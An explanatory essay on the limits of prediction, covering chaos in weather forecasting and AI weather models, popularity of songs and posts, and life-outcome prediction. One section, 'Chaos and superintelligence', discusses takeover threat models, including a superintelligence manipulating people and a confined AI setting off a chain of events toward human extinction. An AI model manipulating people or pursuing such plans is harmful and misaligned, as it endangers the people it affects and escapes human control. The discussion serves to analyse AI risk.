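Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the claim that forecasts cannot reach beyond about two weeks to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, though people usually credit Lorenz. Charney's group found that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the global atmosphere and extrapolated from that rate. The figure has held up surprisingly well, given how crude the model was. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that cutting today's initial errors to a tenth would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Studies with models detailed enough to represent thunderstorms found that errors stopped growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes, and after more than 20 in the tropics.

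Zhang's result suggests that reducing the initial error brings diminishing returns. If errors double every three days, a tenfold reduction should by itself add about ten days, because the error would take about 3.3 doublings to grow back. But if current forecasts are useful for nine or ten days, the estimated gain is only about five days.

These are all estimates of the intrinsic limit, and actual forecasts may fall short of it. In 1972 Lorenz blamed most forecast errors of the time on poor observation of large weather patterns and on imperfect models. Durran and Gingrich (2014), drawing partly on simulations of two winter storms, suggest that errors at large scales may often limit regional forecasts more than errors that spread up from the smallest scales. Buizza, Leutbecher and Thorpe (2015), in *Living with the butterfly effect*, add that a less accurate model loses the information in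 its starting state sooner. Better instruments and models can therefore still improve forecasts a good deal, even if two weeks is close to the limit.

### What ensembles add

Because the starting state is uncertain, forecasters run a model many times, typically 50, from slightly different starting states, producing a set of forecasts called an ensemble. If it rains in 35 of the 50 runs, the forecast might be a 70 percent chance of rain. The spread of the runs also shows how far to trust the forecast, because some weather is much more predictable than average. When the runs stay close together, a ten-day forecast may be quite reliable, but when they scatter early, even a three-day forecast may be of little use.

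Averaging the runs also reduces error. Let the temperature on a given date vary around its long-run average with variance σ². A single forecast made far in advance has no information left about that date, but it still varies just as much as the real weather. Its average squared error is therefore σ² + σ² = 2σ², twice what one would get by always forecasting the long-run average. The mean of n such runs has an expected squared error of

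σ² × (1 + 1/n),

which for 50 runs is 1.02σ². At shorter range, the details on which the runs disagree tend to cancel, while whatever they agree on remains. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2015 study by Roberto Buizza and Martin Leutbecher in which ensemble forecasts had skill up to about 23 days ahead. Part of the gap between 15 and 23 days is therefore a matter of what people are trying to predict.

Probability forecasts can be useful even when nobody can predict the outcome. According to Palmer, relief agencies used to send supplies only after a disaster had struck, because single forecasts were too unreliable. Some now send food, medicine and shelter when the ensemble's probability of extreme weather passes a threshold, which they set in advance by weighing costs and benefits.

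### Why climate is a different question

People can predict that London will be warmer in July next year than in January, but not whether it will rain there on 14 July. Chaos makes the order in which different kinds of weather arrive unpredictable, but it may not change how often each kind occurs. In 1972 Lorenz thought that even weekly average temperatures and rainfall totals might be predictable further ahead than daily weather.

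Lorenz later distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. The first is predicting how average conditions will change over time, for example whether next winter will be colder than usual. This is possible only if something that changes slowly, such as sea surface temperature, the standard example, influences the weather. If a warm patch of ocean lasts for months and makes mild winters more likely, forecasters can adjust the odds they give for the coming winter without knowing the weather on any particular day.

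The second kind of prediction is about how the statistics would differ under other conditions. Lorenz's example, from 1975, was a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Such a prediction compares two sets of possible weather, so a model can get every individual day wrong and still give the right difference. However, it can fail for other reasons. Lorenz considered the possibility that the same conditions allow two climates, one icy and one mild, each lasting for ages before giving way to the other. Even a long simulation might then sample only one. Formulas fitted to observations from a mild period might also be wrong for an ice age.

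### Forecasting with neural networks

AI systems now forecast the weather without explicitly solving the equations of physics. Their developers train a neural network on about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The network takes the state of the atmosphere and outputs the state 6 or 24 hours later. Forecasters can look further ahead by feeding each output back in. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that such models beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures, using a tiny fraction of the computation.

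The success of neural networks at forecasting from past weather records alone would have surprised earlier meteorologists. The obvious way to forecast from records is to find a past day that resembles today and see what followed. A 1994 study estimated that finding a good match for the whole globe would take about 10³⁰ years of records. Neural networks need far less data because they learn general relationships, so they can apply what they learn from a storm in one region to a similar storm elsewhere.

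AI weather models still rely on physics-based models for most of their training data and starting states. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* that AI models can do worse than physics-based models on record-breaking extremes, which are absent from their training data. They expect a similar problem with climate, since nobody has observed the atmosphere under most of the conditions climate scientists ask about.

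### Skill to 33 days, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a neural-network weather model from Google DeepMind, to challenge the two-week limit. They looked for better starting states for 732 forecasts, two for each day of 2020, a year that was not in GraphCast's training data. For each forecast, they began with the standard reanalysis and ran the model for two days. They compared the result with the weather that had occurred and calculated how much each number in the starting state had contributed to the error. They adjusted the starting state slightly, repeated the process many times, and then lengthened the forecast in steps of three days.

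Ten days ahead, the adjusted forecasts had on average 86 percent less squared error than the originals, so the typical error fell by a little over 60 percent. All 732 forecasts improved, and the smallest improvement was 77 percent. For 61 of the dates, Vonich and Hakim extended the adjustment period to 32 days and used more precise arithmetic. They measured how well the forecast's departures from normal air-pressure patterns matched the real ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The match stayed above 0.6, the usual threshold for a useful forecast, for 27.5 days, and some skill was detectable until day 33. The adjustments were no larger than meteorologists' typical errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere.

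Vonich and Hakim conclude that some starting states lead to skilful forecasts far beyond two weeks. But their method for finding those states requires data on the very weather being forecast, so nobody can use it to forecast next month. Lorenz said in 1972 that the limit would be refuted if someone demonstrated that a forecasting scheme "generally yields good results at that range". This method does not pass that test, and Vonich and Hakim say that finding such starting states in real time remains an open problem.

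It is also unclear how far the result applies to the real atmosphere. In a chaotic model, a slight change to the starting state can cause a large change weeks later. Someone who knows the outcome can therefore look for slight changes that lead to it, including ones that cancel the model's faults. This search has limits, since a 32-day forecast contains about 60 times as many numbers as the starting state. But when Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, the squared error fell by only 21 percent at four days, where the gain was greatest, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast. Some forecasts got worse. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which explains some of the difference, but Vonich and Hakim accept that many of the adjustments were corrections for GraphCast's errors.

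On average, the adjustments strengthened the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Other researchers had already found signs that the reanalysis makes this circulation too weak, so at least some of the adjustments appear to correct real errors. But adding the average adjustment to every starting state reduced the error by only 1 or 2 percent, so it accounts for little of the gain.

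### AI models that lack the butterfly effect

GraphCast is also doubtful evidence about the limit because it does not reproduce the real butterfly effect, in which smaller errors grow faster. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig tested for this effect in another AI weather model, Pangu-Weather. They ran pairs of forecasts with ordinary differences between their starting states, then reduced those differences a thousandfold. In a physics-based model, the tiny differences grew very fast at small scales, which soon offset much of the reduction. In Pangu-Weather they did not. Vonich and Hakim found the same in GraphCast, where errors doubled about once a day and did not grow faster when they were smaller. These models are chaotic, but only in the milder way that Lorenz's three equations are.

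Hassanzadeh and colleagues looked for the cause and suspected the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions of the air. Omitting these motions is a form of coarse-graining, like replacing blocks of cells in an automaton with labels, although here the simpler description is only approximate.

They tested the idea on Lorenz 96, an artificial system of equations with 8 slow variables for large weather patterns and 256 fast ones for small-scale motions. They trained some networks on only the slow variables at widely spaced moments, which resembles real weather data, and trained others of identical design on every variable at every step. The networks trained on the coarse data forecast the slow variables well but showed no butterfly effect. Those trained on the complete data showed small differences growing in a way that resembled the butterfly effect, but their forecasts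 of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

More data made the forecasts worse because a network that includes the fast variables has to predict them too. Small errors in those predictions grow quickly and soon spoil the predictions of the slow variables. A network trained without the fast variables avoids this problem because it learns only their average effect on the slow ones, and so it models the system as smoother than it is. In Lorenz 96, errors in the slow variables grew about eight times more slowly in the network trained on the coarsest data than in the true system.

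Hassanzadeh and colleagues then studied real weather with four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which advance the forecast by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version gave skilful forecasts for 9.3 days. The 1-hour version did so for only 2.0 days, but in that version tiny differences grew rapidly, starting at the smallest scales and spreading to larger ones, much as Lorenz argued they would.

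Part of this decline may have a simpler explanation, which is that a 1-hour model takes 24 steps to cover a day and each step adds some error. The Lorenz 96 tests suggest that this doesn't explain all of it, because networks given only the slow variables behaved much the same when the steps were ten times shorter. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that the 1-hour Pangu-Weather shows the true butterfly effect. It produces more small-scale variation than the reanalysis contains, so some of the growth may be unphysical.

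They also trained networks to run the weather backwards, which should be practically impossible. Heat spreads out and motion dies away, so many different pasts lead to nearly the same present, and running the equations in reverse rapidly magnifies small errors. Yet a network trained on real weather reconstructed the past skilfully for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for forecasts. In Lorenz 96, networks lost this ability when they were trained on complete data. This is further evidence that networks trained on coarse data learn a smoother system than the real one.

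Vonich and Hakim offer a different interpretation. Their adjusted forecasts matched real weather for a month using a model that lacked the butterfly effect, so they suggest that small-scale errors may have little influence on large weather patterns in reality too. Hassanzadeh and colleagues accept that an AI model isn't wrong just because it disagrees with a physics-based one. But a network trained without small-scale data provides little evidence about how much the small scales matter. A forecasting scheme that reached three or four weeks without hindsight would settle the question.

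Leaving out the small scales seems to help everyday forecasts. It may hurt ensembles, because small differences must grow at a realistic rate for an ensemble's probabilities to be well calibrated. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suspect that it also contributes to the trouble forecasting unprecedented extremes.

### Chaos and superintelligence

Heninger and Johnson argue in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that chaos would prevent even a machine far more intelligent than any human from predicting much of what people care about. They consider a machine with unlimited intelligence and computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics. It can never know a starting state perfectly, because every instrument has finite precision, and heat and quantum effects add more uncertainty. In a chaotic system, that uncertainty grows until it makes the forecast useless. They conclude that such systems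 offer "diminishing returns to intelligence".

When errors double every three days, measuring the starting state a billion times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 90 days, because a billion is about 30 doublings. If Lorenz's 1969 argument holds for the atmosphere, even that extension is impossible.

*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, compares how much greater intelligence helps in three games. Adults already play noughts and crosses perfectly, while computers have shown that chess can be played much better than the best humans play it. In pinball, nobody can plan a shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it comes back, and more intelligence doesn't help. AI Impacts thinks the human brain may be partly like pinball, because chaos in neurons typically becomes important in less than a second. If so, a superintelligence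 could not find the perfect words to manipulate someone by testing them on a simulated copy of that person's brain, because the copy would soon behave differently from the original.

The argument is weakest for the brain. A person's decisions might depend as little on when a single neuron fires as the pressure of a gas depends on the path of one molecule. AI Impacts concedes that some parts of the brain may not be chaotic, that the statistics of behaviour may be stable, and that people often predict one another successfully. It calls its list of arguments "a springboard for discussion, not a list of conclusions".

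Most of the replies to Heninger and Johnson accept that chaos limits prediction but deny that this limits power very much. One commenter points out that people cannot forecast the weather a month ahead, so they build houses and carry on in any conditions. A good pinball player keeps the ball in the parts of the table where the flippers can control it. Another commenter says that a sensible person would ask a superintelligence for plans that do not depend on unpredictable events, and expects it could find them.

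To steer a system, a controller only needs to forecast it until the next correction. If errors double every three days and the controller measures and corrects the system every day, errors grow by only 26 percent between corrections. A controller that can push the system hard enough to cancel these errors can keep steering it for years. One commenter adds that chaos can help, because a small push at the right moment has large effects later. However, choosing that push requires very accurate knowledge of the system, and other people may be pushing it the other way.

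The argument from chaos works best against plans that have to run for a long time without correction. AI Impacts gives the example of an AI system, confined to a computer, that says something to make its user speak in a slightly different tone to the next person they meet, starting a long chain of events that ends in human extinction. No intelligence could foresee every event in such a chain, but a system that could watch events and keep intervening would not need to.

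A ceiling on some tasks also does not show that humans are near the ceiling on others. AI Impacts itself doubts that humans helped by narrower AI systems could compete with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. Manipulation may be one of them, since people manipulate one another without simulating anyone's brain. One commenter does find some comfort in the argument, because if an AI system had to keep adjusting its influence on someone because that person's mind was chaotic, time out of its reach might undo the effect.

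## Songs and posts: predicting what becomes popular

Eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book, which went on to sell millions of copies. MCA Records spent $2.2 million on the first album of a singer called Carly Hennessy, and it sold 378 copies in three months. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) gives both examples and cites an estimate that major record labels lose money on 90 percent of the artists they sign. These examples don't show that luck played a part, since the eight publishers may simply have misjudged what readers wanted. A book or song comes out only once, so showing the role of luck would mean rerunning history several times from the day of release, much as weather forecasters can run a model fifty times from nearly the same starting state.

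### How early success brings more success

Luck matters more when popularity itself makes things more popular, a process called cumulative advantage. Nobody can listen to everything (the major labels alone were releasing about 6,500 albums a year), so people treat popularity as a sign of quality. They also enjoy talking about songs their friends have heard.

A simple model called Pólya's urn shows how copying can affect popularity. Two equally good songs start with one download each. Every new listener downloads one of them, with a probability equal to that song's share of the downloads so far. If the first listener picks song A, it has two of the three downloads, so the second listener picks it with a probability of two thirds. After two listeners, A is equally likely to have one, two or three of the four downloads. After 1,000 listeners, it is equally likely to have any number from 1 to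 1,001. If the listeners had ignored one another and chosen either song with equal probability, A's share would have been close to half, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points.

A's share settles in every run because each new download changes it less as the total grows, but it settles at a different level each time. Before the first listener arrives, no information about the songs can improve on a forecast of 50 percent, so R² is 0. After n listeners, forecasting that A will keep its current share predicts its eventual share with an R² of n/(n + 2). This is already 0.83 after ten listeners, although the forecaster has learned nothing about why anyone likes either song.

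### The Music Lab

Songs differ in quality, so it takes an experiment to show how much chance adds to their popularity. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) repeated, on a small scale, the process by which songs become popular. Their website, the Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, in two successive experiments. Participants chose songs to play, rated them and could then download them.

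In each experiment, the researchers randomly put about 1,400 people in an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. People in a world could also see how often earlier members of that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads.

The first experiment showed the songs in a grid, in random order. People in the eight worlds had about a 20 percent chance of playing the song that was currently the most popular, and about a 7 percent chance of playing one of average popularity. The second experiment showed the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. The chances were then almost 50 percent for the most popular song and about 5 percent for one of average popularity.

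Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have equal shares of the downloads and approaches 1 when one song has nearly all of them.

| Experiment | Independent group | Eight worlds with visible counts |
|---|---|---|
| First (grid, random order) | 0.24 | 0.28 to 0.42 |
| Second (column, sorted by downloads) | 0.19 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

Salganik and Watts compare the gap between the two experiments to the gap in income inequality between countries like France and countries like Nigeria.

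To measure unpredictability, they compared each song's share of downloads in every pair of worlds and averaged the differences. In both experiments, the worlds differed from one another more than two random halves of the independent group did. The differences were about 50 percent larger in the second experiment than in the first, though this increase was just short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06).

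A song's quality still affected its success. Judged by popularity in the independent group, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could have almost any result. The most appealing songs varied the most in market share, so failures were easier to predict than hits.

Knowing the songs' appeal reduced the forecast error by only 16 percent in the second experiment. A forecast that gave every song an equal share had an average total error of 0.77, on a scale from 0 to 2, while one that used the shares from the independent group had an error of 0.65. This probably understates the value of knowing a song's appeal, because the second forecast left out the effect of visible counts, which on average increased the best songs' lead. A forecaster who allowed for that effect might have done better.

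Salganik and colleagues concluded that such markets have inherent limits on prediction "irrespective of how much skill or information one has". This goes a little too far, because different people joined each world in a different order, and Laplace's intelligence would have known all their tastes and arrival times. In one world, the seventh participant downloaded almost every song, which made the songs' shares of downloads much more equal for a while. But no record company could know such things in advance, so the limit still applies to record companies.

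Salganik and Watts ran a third experiment with 2,930 people who were older and more international. Visible counts produced about as much inequality as in the second experiment, but different songs became popular. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones. Between the first and second experiments, whose audiences were similar, the songs' average ranks across the eight worlds hardly changed (the correlation was 0.93). Averaging over worlds removes much of the luck, just as averaging many weather forecasts removes much of the error, but a record company sees how each song does in only one world.

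### Whether people copy or just click on the top item

In the second experiment, popular songs were also higher on the page, so people may have played them only because they saw them first. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (Epstein, Groh and colleagues, 2021) cites later work by Tad Hogg and Kristina Lerman, who found that position mattered twice as much as social influence. Epstein, Groh and colleagues ran their own experiment to separate the two, using AI-generated pictures of hybrid animals. In 16 worlds, 549 visitors cast 2,370 votes. Half the worlds listed the pictures in order of votes, and half showed them all together in a cluster. Within each layout, half the worlds also displayed the number of votes and made popular pictures larger.

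Showing people the votes raised the average difference between worlds from about 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points of vote share, while the layout had no clear effect. This suggests that copying other people's choices affects popularity separately from position. But the experiment was small, and Epstein and colleagues recruited fewer people than planned and changed how they measured unpredictability.

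An experiment with only ten songs found no effect of social influence. Epstein and colleagues explain this with an analysis of the Music Lab data by Coco Krumme and colleagues, who found that popularity affected which songs people played but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. With ten songs and plenty of time, people can play them all, whatever their popularity. The third Music Lab experiment fits this explanation, because its participants played about twice as many songs as participants in the second, and the outcomes were more predictable.

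A lucky start also has a limited effect on a song's popularity. In another experiment, Salganik and Watts gave songs false download counts. Some songs stayed popular as a result, but the best ones recovered in the long run.

### Splitting success into skill and luck

Martin and colleagues, whose formula for the best possible R² appeared earlier, define skill broadly as everything stable that affects success. For a post on Twitter (now X), this includes the quality of the post and the audience of the person posting it. Everything else is luck. If luck accounts for a fraction F of the variation in success, R² can be at most 1 − F.

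Suppose three equally good posts get 20, 60 and 100 shares, and three equally weak ones get 0, 20 and 40. The average of all six is 40, and the squared differences from it add up to 6,400. Someone who knew each post's skill exactly would predict 60 for each good post and 20 for each weak one, and their squared errors would add up to 3,200 + 800 = 4,000. The fraction of the variation left unexplained, F, is 4,000/6,400 = 0.625, so the best possible R² is 0.375. Luck accounts for most of the variation, even though the good posts average three times as many shares as the weak ones.

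### Forecasting 852 million tweets

Nobody can observe skill directly, so Martin and colleagues approximated it with more and more facts about each tweet and its author. They collected 852 million tweets from February 2015, all linking to popular English-language websites. They trained their models on the first three weeks and forecast how many retweets each tweet from the final week would get. Most got very few, and fewer than 3 percent were retweeted by ten or more people.

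| What the model used | R² |
|---|---|
| The content, including how well the same link had done before | well below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers | almost 0.2 |
| The user's past success as well | 0.42 |
| The same kinds of facts, for only the 183 million tweets with complete data | 0.48 |

A user's past success, measured as the average number of retweets their last 200 tweets received, predicted popularity almost as well on its own as all the facts together. The older Twitter model with an R² of about 0.34 used fewer facts and less data.

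Content still matters. Someone who regularly posts good jokes will have a high average, so past success already reflects the usual quality of a person's posts. The models could not predict which of that person's jokes would do unusually well.

### A simulated Twitter

Martin and colleagues also simulated a network of 7 million users, where they could know everything about a post before it spread. Each user who receives a post passes it on to each neighbour with a fixed probability. A post's quality is r, the average number of new people each person passes it to. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for every combination of 10,000 starting users and 800 values of r, or 8 billion in all. The runs within a combination begin identically, so any differences between them are due to luck.

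When all posts had the same r, set to match the average size of real cascades, a forecaster with perfect knowledge got an R² of 0.93. When r averaged 0.2 and varied by just 15 percent from post to post, R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew every value exactly. Martin and colleagues think this is because posts with a high r can spread much further, and how far they spread varies more.

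The reach of a post is harder to predict as r, the average number of people each person passes it to, approaches 1. A simpler model illustrates this by assuming that everyone has a similar audience and that the number of people each person passes the post to follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of independent events. If r is below 1, the average number of people reached is 1/(1 − r), and the variance is r/(1 − r)³. With r at 0.5, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is also 2. With r at 0.9, the average is 10 but the standard deviation is 30. Small errors in estimating r also matter more at high values, since going from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the average to 20.

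Errors in the forecaster's estimate made the forecasts less accurate in the full simulation too. With r at 0.3, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the typical error rose from 20 to 30 percent of r.

These figures give an intrinsic limit on prediction in the simulation, but not necessarily on Twitter. The simulation uses a random number to determine whether someone passes a post on. Real people may ignore a post because they are asleep or saw it yesterday, and a forecaster might know some of this. Martin and colleagues call their model "a dramatic simplification of reality".

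### Forecasts made after watching the start

Many studies with impressive results let the forecaster see an item's early performance, which researchers call "peeking". In *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) studied photos reshared on Facebook. About half the photos that reach any given number of reshares go on to double it, so a random guess about whether a photo will double is right 50 percent of the time. Their models did much better, and improved as the photos spread further. When different people posted the same photo, the copies spread to very different numbers of people, as in the Music Lab. Yet after seeing the first few reshares of each copy, the models were good at picking the one that would spread furthest.

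Predictions of popularity succeed mostly by using how fast an item spreads at first. In *Predictability of Popularity*, Shulman, Sharma and Cosley (2016) studied songs, books, photos and links on four websites. Using only data on the first five people to adopt an item, they predicted whether it would end up in the more popular half, with up to 83 percent accuracy on Twitter. How quickly those five people adopted the item, on average, was a better predictor than everything else about them and their social networks combined. When they compared only items that had spread equally fast at first, accuracy fell below 65 percent on every site.

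An item may start fast because it is good, or because it was lucky and cumulative advantage amplified that luck. In the urn model, forecasts based on early popularity can be almost perfect even when all the items are identical, so their success is no evidence against a limit on forecasts made before release. They are still useful to a film studio deciding how much to spend on advertising after the opening weekend, but they don't help it decide which film to make.

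In *Prediction of Spotify Chart Success Using Audio and Streaming Features*, Cabansag and Ntegeka (2025) predicted songs' chart success with about 97 percent accuracy. This figure calls for caution because their models used stream counts and chart history as well as the sound of the songs. They report that models given only the sound kept some predictive power. That result is more relevant to anyone choosing songs before release, when there are no streams or chart history to use.

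### Whether a plateau proves a limit

Martin and colleagues found that extra facts barely improved their predictions once they knew a user's past success. Researchers who predict how people's lives turn out have also seen accuracy level off. Martin and colleagues took their result as a sign that much of the remaining variation is intrinsic. This inference is reasonable but weak, because new facts also add nothing when they repeat earlier ones. The study described content mainly by its website, subject and topic, which would not distinguish a funny headline from a dull one on the same subject. Martin and colleagues accept that better data or models might improve the predictions.

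Language models can read the headline, so they can be used to test this. *Forecasting the Buzz* (2025) found that language models predicted the popularity of hashtags poorly when asked for a number. An ordinary statistical model made better forecasts when it was given the language models' written reasoning, and stronger language models improved its forecasts more. The stronger models in that study, GPT-4o and o3-mini, are now old, and current ones may do better. According to *The Influence of Text Variation on User Engagement in Cross-Platform Content Sharing* (2025), earlier studies found that people's guesses about which posts would be popular barely beat chance.

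Other recent results neither confirm nor beat the R² of 0.48, because none gives an R² for the number of retweets predicted before a post goes out. *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (2026) reports gains in R² on Bluesky and Reddit, but its models use data from the start of each discussion. Even with this data, some older models had an R² near or below zero. *Fractional physics-informed neural networks to model social media virality* (2026) predicts the shape of a post's growth on X but does not try to predict its size.

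The limit on prediction may also change. X often changes the algorithm that chooses which posts people see, and the 2026 study of growth on X limits its findings to posts from November 2025 to January 2026. An algorithm that promotes already popular posts would strengthen cumulative advantage and make success harder to predict beforehand. Cumulative advantage would weaken if the algorithm first showed every new post to a large random sample of users, much as it did when people played more songs in the Music Lab.

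## Life outcomes of children in a fifteen-year study

Researchers can follow thousands of people from birth and test how well early records predict what happens to them later, though they can't rerun a person's life the way Salganik and Watts reran the release of 48 songs. In the Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study, researchers have tracked 4,898 families who had a child in a large American city between 1998 and 2000. They deliberately included a high share of unmarried mothers. They interviewed the families when the child was born and again at about ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. At some of these ages they also questioned teachers, visited homes and tested the children.

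Matthew Salganik, who had helped run the Music Lab, and many colleagues turned this study into a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge and published the results in 2020. The 160 teams received nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, all collected between the child's birth and age 9. For 2,121 of the families, they also received six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the main carer had lost a job, and could use this data to train any model they liked. The organisers scored the final entries on 1,591 other families, whose outcomes no team had seen.

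No team made very accurate predictions. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) report in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* that the best R² for grades was 0.19, and that the other five outcomes were also hard to predict. That R² leaves 81 percent of the squared error, so the typical error (√0.81 = 0.9) was only 10 percent smaller than if the team had guessed the average grade for every child. The best entries did only slightly better than a linear regression on four variables an expert had chosen.

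### Predicting 484 outcomes

Six outcomes are a small sample, and the organisers might have picked unusually hard ones. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset…*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, from how often the child ate breakfast to whether a doctor had diagnosed seizures. For each outcome, they tried up to 340 combinations of a method for rescaling the data, a method for selecting up to 50 useful variables and a model type. They also varied the settings for each model type, testing as many as 15,160 models per outcome.

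The best of 15,160 models will look good partly by luck, so Cantrell and colleagues scored it on families they had not used to choose it. They split the families into five groups, chose the best model using four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until each group had been the test group once.

The median R² was 0.03. R² was zero or below for 31 percent of the outcomes, so guessing the average would have predicted them at least as well. On the outcomes that both studies covered, the automated procedure did about as well as the winners of the Challenge, so careless modelling is unlikely to explain the low scores.

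A few outcomes were much easier to predict:

| Outcome at age 15 | R² |
|---|---|
| Main carer is married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 |
| Child's height | 0.62 |
| Child's body mass index | 0.59 |
| Household income | 0.53 |
| Median of all 484 outcomes | 0.03 |

These outcomes tend to change slowly or steadily, so records from the child's first nine years already contain much of the information needed to predict them, and a simple method can extract most of it. As a baseline, Cantrell and colleagues used a regression on the single variable most closely related to each outcome. They defined skill as the winning model's R² minus the baseline's, which differs slightly from the share of the baseline's error that a forecast removes. The median skill was 0.01 across all outcomes and only 0.06 even among the most predictable tenth, where the median R² was 0.35.

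A simple regression predicted height as well as the winning model, with an R² of 0.62, after Cantrell and colleagues added one variable by hand, the child's height at age 9 relative to other children. Height had looked like an exception, with a skill of 0.29, because the regression first used only the best single variable, the child's sex, and reached an R² of 0.33.

Predictions of outcomes that concerned only a parent had a median R² of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for those that concerned only the child. In earlier years, interviewers had asked about the parents' outcomes more often than the children's, but the gap remained for outcomes they had never asked about. Adults' lives may be more predictable because they are more settled than teenagers', though the data don't distinguish this from the effects of other differences between the two sets of questions.

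Composite scales were also easier to predict than single items, with a median R² of 0.06 rather than 0.02. The scale for material hardship, for example, averages 11 answers about hunger, eviction, unpaid bills and similar troubles. Cantrell and colleagues had expected this because the quirks of individual answers tend to cancel out.

Suppose a scale averages 11 answers, and one fifth of the variation in each answer reflects a hardship common to all of them, while the rest is unrelated noise. A model that accounts for 10 percent of the variation in the hardship will have an R² of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for a single answer. Averaging the 11 answers divides the variance of the noise by 11. The hardship then makes up 1/(1 + 4/11), or 73 percent, of the variation, and R² rises to about 0.07. Adding more answers can't raise R² above 0.1, because averaging reduces the noise but doesn't help the model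 predict the hardship itself any better.

### Irreducible error and learning error

Lundberg and colleagues split prediction error into two parts. Let X be everything the survey recorded about a child up to age 9, Y the child's grades at 15, and m(X) the average grades of all children with that same record. If a model predicts f(X), its expected squared error is

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − m(X))²] + E[(m(X) − f(X))²].

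The first term on the right is irreducible error, which arises because children with identical records have different outcomes. The second is learning error, which arises when the model's prediction differs from those children's average outcome. Suppose four children with identical records have grades of 2.0, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.0, on the American scale where 4 is the top. The best single prediction for them is their average, 3.0, which has an average squared error of 0.625. A model that predicts 2.8 has an average squared error of 0.665, and the extra 0.04 is learning error.

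"Irreducible" here means that no model could remove the error using the facts in the survey. The error isn't necessarily an intrinsic limit, because the answers to a new question might distinguish the four children. By contrast, the luck that Martin and colleagues define would remain even if a forecaster knew everything stable about each child.

### What 40 families said

Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families to learn where the irreducible error came from. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the best Challenge model's predictions, and some whose grades it had predicted well. The lead interviewer did not know the child's grades, so could not steer the conversation towards explaining them.

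One boy, called Charles in the study, attended school online and usually worked in the family dining room, where his parents could see him. In the term when the survey recorded his grades, he worked in the basement and often played video games. His grades averaged 1.75, although the model had predicted 3.15. His mother eventually noticed and stopped him from working downstairs, and his grades recovered. This happened years after the last data the model could use, so no survey of nine-year-olds could have captured it. A prediction of his average over all of high school would probably have been much closer, because he said he got As in every later year.

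Other errors came from facts that the survey could have recorded. The mother of a girl called Lola was involved in dangerous illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour looked after Lola before school, and her grandparents provided an address that got her into a better school. The survey had not measured this help. Lola's grades averaged 3.75, compared with a prediction of 3.04.

Hennessey, another girl, had said in the survey at age 9 that she was "not very close" to her mother, the most distant of the four possible answers. In her interview, she described physical fights and said that her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. The model predicted an average of 2.71, but she got 1.25. Children with much milder troubles at home could have given the same survey answer.

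Interviews like these can't show how much of the total error each cause accounts for. The families were explaining events with hindsight, and other children may have spent a term in a basement without any harm to their grades. But the interviews suggest why adding questions wouldn't easily fix the problem. Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of missing variables that would have greatly improved the predictions. One teenager had a wealthy mentor in another state, and another had a landlord who built him a home gym. A survey would need many extra questions to cover such things, and each would matter to only a few children.

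Extra questions also make learning harder. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be 2^12,942 possible records, and the teams had only 2,121 children to learn from. If an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and a model considered them only singly and in pairs, it would still have 500,500 numbers to estimate. More questions would reduce irreducible error but might increase learning error. Data on more children would reduce only learning error. Lundberg and colleagues therefore expect low predictability to be normal in surveys that follow people over many years.

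### Bigger registers and better questions

These results don't prove that children's lives are inherently unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that anyone drawing that conclusion from the Challenge must first rule out other explanations, such as too few families in the data or missing variables.

Government registers can solve the first problem because they cover whole countries. In 2024, Germans Savcisens and colleagues published life2vec, a neural network trained on Danish registers. It processes the events in a person's life, such as a new job or a diagnosis, much as a language model processes the words in a sentence.

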